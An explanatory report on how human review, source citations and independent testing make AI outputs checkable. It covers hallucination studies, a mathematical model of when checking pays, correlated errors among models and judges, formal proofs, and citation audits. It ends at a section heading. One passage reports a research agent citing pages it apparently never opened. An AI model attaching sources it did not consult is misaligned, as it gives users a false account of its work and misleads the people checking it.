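# Human review, source citations and independent testing as ways to make AI outputs checkable

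## What makes an AI output checkable

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and write by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Companies build them into products that answer questions, write reports and recommend decisions. Some of these products answer only from what the model learned in training. Others use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first fetches documents and the model then writes its answer from them. A deep research agent does this on a larger scale, running many searches by itself and writing a long report with citations.

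All AI models make mistakes, and users often cannot find them by reading the output. The best-known kind is the hallucination, content that a model states as fact although it is invented or contradicted by the evidence. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucinations as false or unsupported content that is also fluent and grammatically correct, which makes them hard to spot.

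Users need AI outputs to be checkable, meaning that a person can find the errors using the material the product supplies, without spending more effort than the check is worth. Organisations have three main ways to achieve this. A person can review each output before anyone uses it, the product can show the sources behind its claims, or an outside party can test the product.

### Why fluent text hides errors

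A one-page brief giving three companies' revenue, net income and operating margin (operating income as a share of revenue) for one quarter contains nine figures. A reader can check all of them against the companies' filings with the US securities regulator. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on the time that AI saves, uses this brief in a thought experiment and then in a real experiment. For the real experiment, Lijo planted wrong figures that looked ordinary in AI-written drafts: a number from an earlier period, a year-to-date total in place of the quarter's, a figure belonging to another company, a number with two digits swapped, and a margin calculated from the wrong line.

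Clumsy writing can warn a reader that a human author was careless, but a language model's wrong figures appear in sentences as well written as those containing its right ones. This happens because of how developers train the models. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes the main training objective as making the next word probable, which rewards coherence and plausibility over truth.

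Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers can judge an answer from its text alone. They showed 122 people answers from three models, with explanations that the models had written, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. Then they calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. People scored about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The models' internal probabilities, which users do not normally see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information that the text did not convey. In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People did better when the wording matched the model's internal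 confidence (for example, "I am not sure"), so developers can convey some of this information in the text.

Those models are old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o), most participants had no expertise in the subjects, and the researchers chose questions on which the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. Current models would get far more of these questions right, but it is hard to see why their remaining errors would be easier to spot.

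People who notice hallucinations seem to notice the poorly made ones. In the survey behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants had knowingly encountered a hallucination, and 58% of those said poor content quality gave it away. Participants could not report the errors they missed. One said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

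Some errors leave clues in the output. In Lijo's experiment, the reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could look up between one and nine lines of the filings. It corrected 89% of the figures that belonged to another company, but only 44 to 67% of the other kinds of error. A figure copied from a neighbouring company appears twice in the brief, which gives the reviewer a hint that a transposed digit does not. *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026) similarly distinguishes obvious from elusive errors in systems that describe images. People see at a glance that a described object is missing from the image, but struggle to spot a wrong texture or a misread word.

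A development lead at an aviation software firm, interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), described the "8 out of 10 correct" problem. Most of the output is right, but nobody knows which part is wrong, so the user has to check all ten items or accept the two bad ones.

### Correct, trusted and checkable

An AI output is correct if it matches the facts, trusted if people assume it does, and checkable if people can find out whether it does. These three properties are easy to confuse.

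Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, strictly distinguish accuracy from trust. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if some group of people assumes that it is accurate. Neither property implies the other, since a system can be accurate without anyone being able to establish it, and people can trust an inaccurate system on incomplete evidence. They need this distinction for a mathematical proof about whole systems, but it also applies to a single brief.

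Trust is an attitude, distinct from what people do with an output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Over-reliance is acting on an AI output when it is wrong. A person with a strong automation bias who receives only correct outputs has not over-relied on them, so researchers need to know the right answers before they can count over-reliance.

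*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defines verification as determining whether an answer is correct, and illustrates it with a maze. Suppose an AI system reports that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. A person who receives only a "yes" must either solve the maze or trust the answer. If the system also draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds. Checking an answer is faster than solving the problem, provided the system supplies the right material.

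Most explanations from AI systems describe how the system reached its answer, for example by highlighting the words that weighed most in its decision, which leaves the person no better able to tell whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results on people who made decisions with AI advice. In five, the explanation allowed the person to verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow this, and no such gain could be credited to it. The pattern is very lopsided, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because the results were already public when Fok and Weld sorted them.

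An output can also gain trust without becoming more checkable. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) describe an assistant that writes, "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." Mentioning the notice makes the sentence sound authoritative, but without a link the user has nothing to open. In 368,644 exchanges where a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% of the assistants' answers appealed to research, experts or other outside authorities, and 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The saved records may lack links that users saw on screen, so the true gap could be smaller.

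Evaluators in the study by Oliveira and colleagues often confused whether an answer was correct with whether a source supported it, even though their task was to keep the two apart. An answer can have either property without the other. If a brief gives nine correct figures and no references, its reader has no quick way to confirm them. A brief with two wrong figures is still quite useful if it gives an exact reference for each number, because the reader can correct the errors. Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, also separate whether a coding system's output does the job from whether anyone can check, test or explain it, and list both as grounds for relying on the system. Checkability can even substitute for trust. One practitioner interviewed by Bosch and colleagues said that he does not trust AI at all, but he works with it behind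 human validation and quality gates.

The words "at a cost worth paying" matter in the definition because checking usually costs more than writing. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of AI-written misinformation, the cheapest models produced an article for about 0.1 cents, and checking it with an AI fact-checker cost more than 20 cents.

### Three methods applied to one brief

Lijo's thought experiment uses invented times to describe a familiar situation. A brief takes 90 minutes to write by hand, and two analysts get the same AI draft of it. One checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes, passing on two escaped errors, which are errors that get through every check and reach the person who uses the output.

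If the analysts' employer requires someone to compare the brief with the filings before it goes to a client, the employer has set up a review stage, a point in a workflow where a person must approve, correct or reject an AI output before it takes effect. Many writers call this a human in the loop. Review stages range from a glance and a signature to a full recalculation, and this affects how many errors they catch. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer corrected none of 25 faulty briefs when it could look up nothing, since the right figures were only in the filings, and all 25 when it could look up all nine lines. When it could choose how much to check, every wrong figure it missed was in a brief where it had opened none of the lines that would have exposed the error. These results are not direct evidence about people, who also misread lines they do open.

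Citations make it easier to compare the brief's figures with their sources. The brief gives a link next to each figure, ideally to the exact line of the income statement rather than the first page of a long filing. A citation can fail on citation support, if the source doesn't contain the claim attached to it, or on source suitability, if it isn't a credible kind of source for the question. A blog post that repeats the revenue figure correctly supports the claim but is a poor source for a client brief, while the company's own filing is an excellent source but doesn't support the claim if its figure is different. Even with a link to the exact line, the reader has to pick the right column, because a second-quarter filing normally prints three-month and six-month results side by side. Every new reader has to repeat that work, a point that *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should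 Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes about scientific papers.

In an independent test, a party that neither built nor sells a product measures its outputs. If the product writes briefs from filings, the tester orders many briefs, checks every figure against the filings and reports how often the briefs are wrong. The argument for independence is an old one in software. A telecoms architect told Bosch and colleagues that whoever writes the code should not also write its tests, because the tests will then check what the code does instead of what it should do.

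In Lijo's test, a second model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs without an error of its own. If 2.1% of its briefs were wrong, that would happen only about one time in twenty, so he concludes with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. He notes that this is generous, because the 140 briefs covered only 20 sets of filings. A buyer can use such a figure to judge how much checking the briefs need, but it doesn't make any single brief easier to check or show a client that a particular brief is wrong.

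| | Review stage | Citations | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | A person in the organisation that uses the output | Any reader who opens the source | A party that neither built nor sells the product |
| What | Every output that reaches the stage | One claim at a time | A sample of outputs |
| When | Before the output takes effect | During reading or later | Before purchase, or at intervals |
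| Who pays | The organisation, in staff time for each output | The vendor for the links, each reader for following them | The tester or its funder, once per test |
| Error out of reach | A wrong figure on a line the reviewer never looks up | A claim with no citation, or a fact the brief leaves out | The particular brief that is wrong today |

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers use theory to work out what should happen under stated assumptions, such as how long a sensible analyst would spend checking drafts that are wrong one time in ten. Theory can explain a pattern and predict others, but someone still has to measure whether real analysts behave that way.

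Auditing citations means opening the sources cited in a product's answers and grading them. An audit can show whether the citations are sound, but not whether anybody reads them. Ouyang and Narechania (2026) examined both questions in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*. They scored 1,517 references from nine chat products for qualities such as timeliness and authority, and found averages from 11.65 to 15.48 out of 20. They also watched 12 students use the same products. On every product, the students clicked on or hovered over fewer than a quarter of the references, and they were mostly very satisfied with the answers. Twelve students are too few to generalize from, and the data date from July 2025, but the two results together show why a good audit result does not guarantee that anyone catches an error.

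To find out whether people catch errors, researchers run experiments in which some answers are deliberately wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, and used a browser extension to record which pages they opened. 82 people consulted websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 never did. About 1% of the non-AI pages people opened came from links the chatbot had supplied. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared kinds of help with checking. Passages from the source document and AI-written explanations both sped up checking, but the explanations led people to rely more on the answers and to miss more of the wrong ones. Running the same kind of experiment with professionals instead of ordinary readers measures how many errors a review stage stops. These experiments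 are less realistic than everyday use because participants know they are in a study and the researchers pick the questions.

Records of everyday use show whether people check AI output when no researcher has asked them to. Biswas and Lin studied replies to checkable claims and found that 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer. Surveys suggest that checking is more common. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and about 75% of those who answered the question said that they check AI output at least some of the time. The two numbers are compatible because the 75% can include someone who checks one answer in twenty, and conversation logs don't record checks that users make elsewhere. Logs also don't show whether an answer was right, so they can't be used to measure how often people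 should have questioned an assistant, only how often they did.

A product test measures only how often the finished product fails under test conditions. The result applies to the version and kind of task tested. For example, a product that copies nine figures correctly may still do badly on a brief that depends on the footnotes.

Audits and product tests often need more grading than people can do, so many use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the outputs of other models. The judge's mistakes then affect the results. On the 42,000 examples in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), models were moderately good at recognising that a text contained a factual error, but much worse at locating and correcting it.

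## The theory of checking: costs, error rates and missed errors

A reviewer who checks an AI draft spends time now to avoid larger losses later. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how often the drafts are wrong, how quickly the reviewer can find an error, and how much harm a missed error does. Lijo's mathematical model of this choice describes a reviewer who makes the best possible use of their time, providing a standard for comparison with real reviewers.

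### When checking is worth the time

Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q, and a reviewer checks it for V minutes. If there is an error, the chance of finding it in that time is

1 − exp(−V/k)

where exp is the exponential function and k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The formula comes from search theory, which Bernard Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. With k = 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen, so each extra five minutes finds fewer than the last.

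An error that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair. An error that escapes costs c minutes, which somebody else often has to spend. Finding an error therefore saves c − R minutes. The chance of finding one in the first minute is roughly q/k, because the draft has to contain an error and the error has to turn up in that minute. The first minute of checking saves (q/k) × (c − R) minutes on average, and it is worth spending only if this is more than one minute. Checking therefore pays only if

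q > k/(c − R).

In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, or ten hours of work to undo the damage. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If fewer than one draft in 118 is wrong, checking takes more time than it saves.

### Why a better model makes work faster but not cleaner

Checking becomes less valuable as it goes on, because an error, if there was one, has probably turned up already. The reviewer should stop when the chance of an undiscovered error, q × exp(−V/k), has fallen to the threshold. Solving for V gives the best checking time:

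V = k × ln(q/threshold)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A reviewer who follows this rule always lets through errors at the threshold rate, however often the AI model is wrong. The model's error rate affects only how long the reviewer takes to get there.

| Model's error rate | Checking time per draft | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
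| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

Replacing a model that is wrong 10% of the time with one that is wrong 1% of the time saves 11.5 minutes per draft, but the client receives the same number of errors. Going from 1% to 0.5% saves less than a minute, but it is the first improvement the client would notice, because the reviewer stops checking below the threshold and every further gain in accuracy reaches the client.

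Above the threshold, making errors easier to find is a better way to reduce missed errors. If the average search time falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, perhaps because the draft now links each figure to its source, the threshold falls to 0.42%. With a model that is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer then checks for 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3 and misses half as many errors. Lijo has not tested either prediction.

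### The cost of trusting a model too much

The reviewer in this model needs to know how often the drafts are wrong. Suppose the true rate is 10%. One reviewer knows this, and another believes it is 1%. Each applies the formula correctly to the rate they believe.

| Average per draft | Knows the rate is 10% | Believes the rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time | 12.3 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Checking and repair time | 13.3 minutes | 1.0 minute |
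| Drafts that go out with an error | 0.85% | 8.5% |
| Later cost of escaped errors | 5.1 minutes | 50.8 minutes |
| Total, before rounding the parts | 18.3 minutes | 51.8 minutes |

The second reviewer appears to be about 12 minutes faster on each draft, so a manager who timed only the review would prefer them. But after counting the time spent dealing with missed errors, the reviewer's mistaken belief adds 33.5 minutes per draft. For a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m but still does some checking, Lijo derives a loss of k × (m − 1 − ln m). Overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten adds only 7 minutes per draft, so a reviewer who is unsure of the rate should assume a high one.

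Lijo tested part of this theory in the experiment with AI-written financial briefs. The reviewers were AI models, not people, and were told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes. Checking all nine lines of the filings therefore counted as 27 minutes, and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

In one part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts were wrong, but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and nine of the 40 briefs went out with a wrong figure. When Lijo gave the true rate, the reviewer looked something up every time and no errors got through. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but led to a later loss of 135 minutes. Skipping the check was reasonable given what the reviewer had been told, because 3% is below the 4.5% threshold for checking.

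In another 40 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this did not solve the problem. In 26 of those reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified but still checked nothing.

The experiment is good evidence that a false error rate can stop an AI reviewer from checking, but it tested only one reviewer model, with planted errors and with costs that Lijo had written into the model's instructions. People may also check too little because of automation bias, which the theory leaves out. The experiment could not test whether better drafts leave the escape rate unchanged, because nine lookups always exposed the error, whereas real documents seldom allow such a complete search.

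### What happens when the assumptions fail

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one important error, that repairs always work, and that the reviewer never mistakes a correct figure for a wrong one. The reviewer also decides in advance how long to check, and counts every cost, including costs to other people.

The exact results depend on the search formula. Lijo tried two alternatives, one in which errors become harder to find as the search goes on and one in which they become easier. The escape rate was no longer constant in either. Trusting the model too much still never made the work slower or left fewer errors in it, and Lijo proves that this holds for any search formula.

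The result also changes if the reviewer stops at the first error instead of reading for a fixed time. In the example, 0.60% of drafts then go out with an error when the model is wrong 30% of the time, 0.77% when it is wrong 10%, and 0.84% when it is wrong 2%. The share rises slightly as the model improves because the reviewer has less reason to look hard.

The assumption about costs probably matters most in practice. Suppose an escaped error takes up 600 minutes of people's time, but the reviewer cares about only 60 of them because clients and colleagues lose the rest. The reviewer's own threshold for checking is then 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. They won't check at all if the model is wrong 10% of the time, although their employer would want them to spend 12 minutes on each draft.

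Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse this conflict with a similar model. A worker chooses whether to give a task to an AI system and how hard to verify the result, but has different gains and losses from the outcome than the employer does. They show that some workers with no bias or mistaken beliefs will sensibly check less than the employer wants, and that the employer can end up worse off than before the AI arrived. Two workers who are almost equally good at spotting errors may also behave very differently, with one checking the AI's work and the other handing tasks over and checking nothing.

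Lijo's AI reviewer was similarly abrupt. In 96% of the reviews where it had the true error rate, it made either no lookups or all nine, even though a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

An organisation using the model also has to estimate how many hours it loses to an escaped error, which Lijo does not measure. If that loss is 100 hours instead of ten and the other numbers in the example stay the same, the threshold falls from 0.85% to about 0.08%.

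### Review time limits how much AI can speed up work

A person still needs time to review a model's work, however fast the model produces it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, had experts compare the work of AI models with that of professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. For 220 of these tasks, a professional needed 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to review an AI model's version. GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, took about four and a half minutes, which is 90 times faster than the professional if review time is excluded.

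Review removes most of that advantage. Experts rated GPT-5's work better than the professional's on 39% of tasks. If the professional reviews every output and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the work goes only 1.12 times faster. With GPT-4o, an older model whose work was rated better on 12.5% of tasks, the work went slower than it would have without AI.

Lijo points out that redoing every losing draft is a pessimistic assumption, since many need only small fixes. If the fixes took no time, the speedup would be 404/(4.5 + 109), or about 3.6. This is the maximum for GPT-5 on these tasks, even if it were more accurate. Today's models do much better work than GPT-5, but even a model that wrote perfect drafts instantly would reach only 3.7 if a person still spent 109 minutes reviewing each one.

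The 109 minutes come from experts grading a task for the first time, and Patwardhan and colleagues expect reviews to get faster with practice. However, their calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad draft, and it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

### Explanations help if they make answers easier to verify

As Fok and Weld argue, explanations improve decisions mainly when they let a person verify the answer. In the checking model, such an explanation reduces k, which can shorten reviews without letting more errors through.

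In one of their hypothetical examples, an AI system picks the right label for an image only 10% of the time, but explains its answers so well that people can always tell when it is right. A person who is 80% accurate alone accepts those correct answers and labels the other 90% of images at their usual accuracy, which brings them to 82% overall. Even a very inaccurate system therefore helps a little if people can quickly tell which of its answers are right.

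The material offered for checking has to fit the question. In Fok and Weld's maze example, where the system draws a path to the exit, even 90% of the path would probably help. But if the question is which of three exits is nearest, they predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each one. By the same reasoning, a report that recommends one of three suppliers is hard to check if it gives evidence about only that supplier.

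Some explanations can confirm an answer but can't refute it. For example, if a path drawn through a maze crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but a different path may still work.

The same kind of explanation can help people check an AI's answer on one task but not on another. A reader can confirm where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia. Highlighted phrases in a film review aren't enough to confirm that the review is positive, because the rest of the text may point the other way. For predictions such as whether a defendant will reoffend, no explanation can let a judge verify the answer in advance.

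An explanation can let people check an answer without describing how the system actually reached it. Fok and Weld accept that an accurate description helps developers find faults in a system, but for a single decision they consider it less important than verifiability.

### How many clean results show that checking is unnecessary

An organisation can also save time by skipping review, which makes sense if the model's error rate is below the threshold. Somebody has to check a sample of outputs carefully to establish that it is.

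A tester who checks n independent outputs and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. This limit is about 10% for 30 outputs and 1% for 300. It follows from the chance that all n outputs are correct, which is (1 − q)^n if the true error rate is q. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/q.

In the example with a threshold of 0.85%, a tester must check 352 drafts and find them all correct before the organisation can justify skipping the review. If one draft is wrong, the tester needs about 560 in total. An outside tester can do this work once for many buyers, but buyers should compare the sample size of any test they rely on with these numbers.

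This arithmetic holds only if the drafts are independent and resemble the ones the organisation will use, and if the tester finds every error. If the tester misses half the errors, finding none in 352 drafts shows only that the true error rate is below about 1.7%.

Testers and buyers also need to agree on what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes from three AI scribes, products that listen to medical consultations and write the clinical notes. The share of notes with a flagged error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending only on how strict the review standard was. A product's error rate therefore depends on the standard used, so there is no single rate to compare with the threshold.

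### Two checks are seldom as good as they look

Many organisations put two checks in a row, such as an analyst followed by an editor. Multiplying their miss rates gives the share of errors that get past both only if the checks fail independently, meaning that the editor is as likely to catch an error the analyst missed as any other error. In that case, two checks that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4%.

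Suppose instead that half the errors are easy and both people always catch them, while each person misses 40% of the hard half. Each still misses 20% of all errors. But 16% of the hard errors get past both people, which is 8% of all errors and twice the 4% found by multiplying their overall miss rates. In general, the share of errors that gets past both people is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of those rates, which measures how far the same errors are hard for both.

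Decades ago, software engineers hoped to make systems reliable by having separate teams write the same program. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two classic models of this approach. Eckhardt and Lee explained that separate teams still tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Littlewood and Miller added that teams with deliberately different methods can do better than they would if their failures were independent, provided each is strong where the other is weak. An analyst who compares figures with the filings and an editor who recalculates the margins might be such a pair.

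AI systems also tend to fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write 48 versions of a missile-launch program and ran them all on a million inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Combining versions still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority vote among three.

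Combining votes from several LLM judges can improve accuracy much less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven model families to decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was 72.0% accurate and its best member 71.8%, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Kohli estimates that the panel's votes contained as much information as 2.2 independent votes.

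That study counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are matters of opinion. Several of the models are also old. But better models may not fix the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models than among inaccurate ones, and more among models from the same developer.

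When one model writes and a similar model reviews, both may find the same things difficult, so the reviewer may miss more of the writer's real errors than of planted ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes a way to measure this. The tester multiplies the writer's error rate by the reviewer's miss rate on planted errors, then compares the result with the share of errors that actually escape. If the writer is wrong on 10% of drafts and the reviewer misses 20% of planted errors, 2% of drafts should go out wrong if the two fail independently. If 5% do, the planted errors have made the reviewer look much better than it is. Lijo's writer and reviewer were both Claude models, but the writer made no errors of its own, so the experiment could not show whether they share blind spots.

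Even an independent second check may not be worth its cost. In Lijo's model, the first reviewer stops when the error rate has reached the threshold, so a second reviewer with the same skills and costs should do nothing. A second check makes more sense if it is much cheaper than the first or finds different errors.

### Computer-checked proofs still need people to check the statement

Mathematics is the field where AI output comes closest to not needing a person to read and check it. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Mathematicians most often write such proofs in Lean, a programming language whose kernel, a small central program, accepts a proof only if every step follows.

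Formal proofs used to take a great deal of work. The one for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, could be checked without anyone having to read it line by line. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several separately written checking programs had accepted the proof.

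Several programs are used for the same reason as several reviewers. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that a bug in one checker will hopefully be absent from another. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs and exposed a number of them in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Breitner responded by writing a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The communities used it to check the Riemann proof.

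A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

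People would notice that mistake quickly, because nobody can prove a false statement. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is harder to notice. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, and about 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of those results does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

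Some statements are much harder to check than others. The Riemann hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had examined the wording, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that version. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement of this theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the most intricate definitions.

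Few AI outputs allow this kind of proof, but many have parts that allow something similar. In Lijo's experiment, a simple program compared every figure in the finished briefs with the filings. Such a program can confirm that nine figures are correct, but a person still has to decide whether they are the ones the client needs.

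## Audits of whether cited sources support the answer

A link beside each figure in an AI-written brief saves the reader time only if the linked page contains the figure. In the main audits of 2025 and 2026, most products failed this test on between 20% and 60% of their citations. The range is wide partly because products differ and partly because researchers disagree about what counts as support.

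### How an answer gets its citations

According to *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, once a system has fetched its pages, it usually puts their text and the user's question into one prompt and has a model write an answer with citations that link to the pages.

The simplest way to produce citations is to have the model write them as it answers. Each page gets an identifier, the prompt instructs the model to put the right one after each factual claim, and software can then turn the identifiers into links. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how AI search products choose what to cite, uses a prompt of this kind, which also forbids identifiers that the search did not return. However, the model predicts an identifier just as it predicts any other text, so it can put a real page's identifier after a claim that the page doesn't contain. A model that writes out whole web addresses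 can also invent one.

Developers can instead have the model write the answer first, then use a separate step to find pages that match each sentence. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a comparison of the two approaches that found a trade-off between how many claims get a citation and how many of the citations are correct.

Some interfaces also return the exact passage. Anthropic's Citations API, for developers building on its Claude models, gives the character position of each cited passage in the source document. According to Anthropic's *search results* documentation, developers can supply their own documents, and the answer then automatically cites them wherever it draws on them. Anthropic's *web search tool* returns up to 150 characters of the cited page with each citation.

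An exact passage is quick to read, but it may cover only part of the claim. In an example from Anthropic, the answer is that the mathematician Claude Shannon was born on 30 April 1916 in Petoskey, Michigan. The accompanying Wikipedia extract includes the date but ends before any birthplace, so a reader has to open the page to confirm the town.

Each stage of this process can fail in its own way. For a brief on company results, the failures might look like this:

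| Stage | What goes wrong | What the reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | The search returns an unsuitable kind of source | A blog post instead of the company's filing |
| Writing the claim | The model changes or adds to what the source contains | A filing with a different revenue figure |
| Attaching the citation | The model picks the wrong page or invents an address | A page on another topic, or an error message |
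| After the answer appears | The page moves or disappears | An error message where a real source used to be |

### A source can support a claim that came from somewhere else

*Correctness is not faithfulness in retrieval augmented generation attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model relied on that source. If a model remembers Shannon's birthplace from training and cites a Wikipedia page that it never used but that confirms the answer, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

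Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied the inner workings of a model that answers from retrieved documents. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), they found that the model's decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. Researchers cannot see inside commercial products, but the products' behaviour gives some clues. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. For the rest, it may have relied on short extracts from search results or on memory. The list of citations can also omit pages that the system did read, so *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating it as a complete record of what the system retrieved.

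For someone checking a single claim, support matters more than faithfulness. If the filing contains the revenue figure, the reader has confirmed it, wherever the model got it from. Faithfulness matters more when facts change. If a company corrects its filing, a model that writes from memory may repeat the old figure while linking to the corrected filing. The large audits measure only support, because outsiders can compare an answer with the cited page but usually can't see what a commercial model relied on.

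### How an audit works

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), an early audit, found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences in AI search engines' answers. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of audit for medical questions with a system called SourceCheckup. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, they found that between 50% and 90% of answers from seven models were not fully supported by the sources cited, and that even GPT-4o with web search left about 30% of individual statements unsupported.

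Later audits follow the same steps. Software splits an answer into separate claims, fetches the text of every cited page, and uses an LLM to judge whether each page supports the claim that cites it. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared each claim with every source the answer listed, instead of only the ones it cited. This took about 80,000 checks.

Their worked example shows why the extra comparisons are useful. An answer contains seven statements, six of them relevant to the question, and lists five sources. Four of its seven citations lead to a source that supports the statement, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. But there are ten pairs in which a listed source supports a statement, and the answer cites only four of them, so its thoroughness is 40%. One of the six relevant statements has no support in any source. Three of the five sources would be enough to support everything else,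 so the other two are unnecessary.

These are four of the eight measures in DeepTRACE. The others are the share of statements relevant to the question, the share of listed sources that the answer never cites, and, for debate questions, whether the answer is one-sided and whether it is also overconfident.

In August 2025, researchers put 303 questions to public AI search and deep research products. Of these, 168 were debate questions and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The paper's summary gives a citation accuracy of 40–80% for deep research products. GPT-5's deep research mode did best, at 79.1%, while GPT-5 with ordinary web search reached 31.4%.

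The figures for citation accuracy are more believable than some of the others. For Perplexity's deep research mode, the paper reports that 58.0% of citations were accurate but that 97.5% of relevant statements had no support in any listed source. The paper's other averages imply that each answer had about six citations, three or four of them accurate, but that only one answer in six contained a supported relevant statement. This could happen if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant, but then the 97.5% figure would be a poor measure of how well the product supports its claims.

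### Links that never existed

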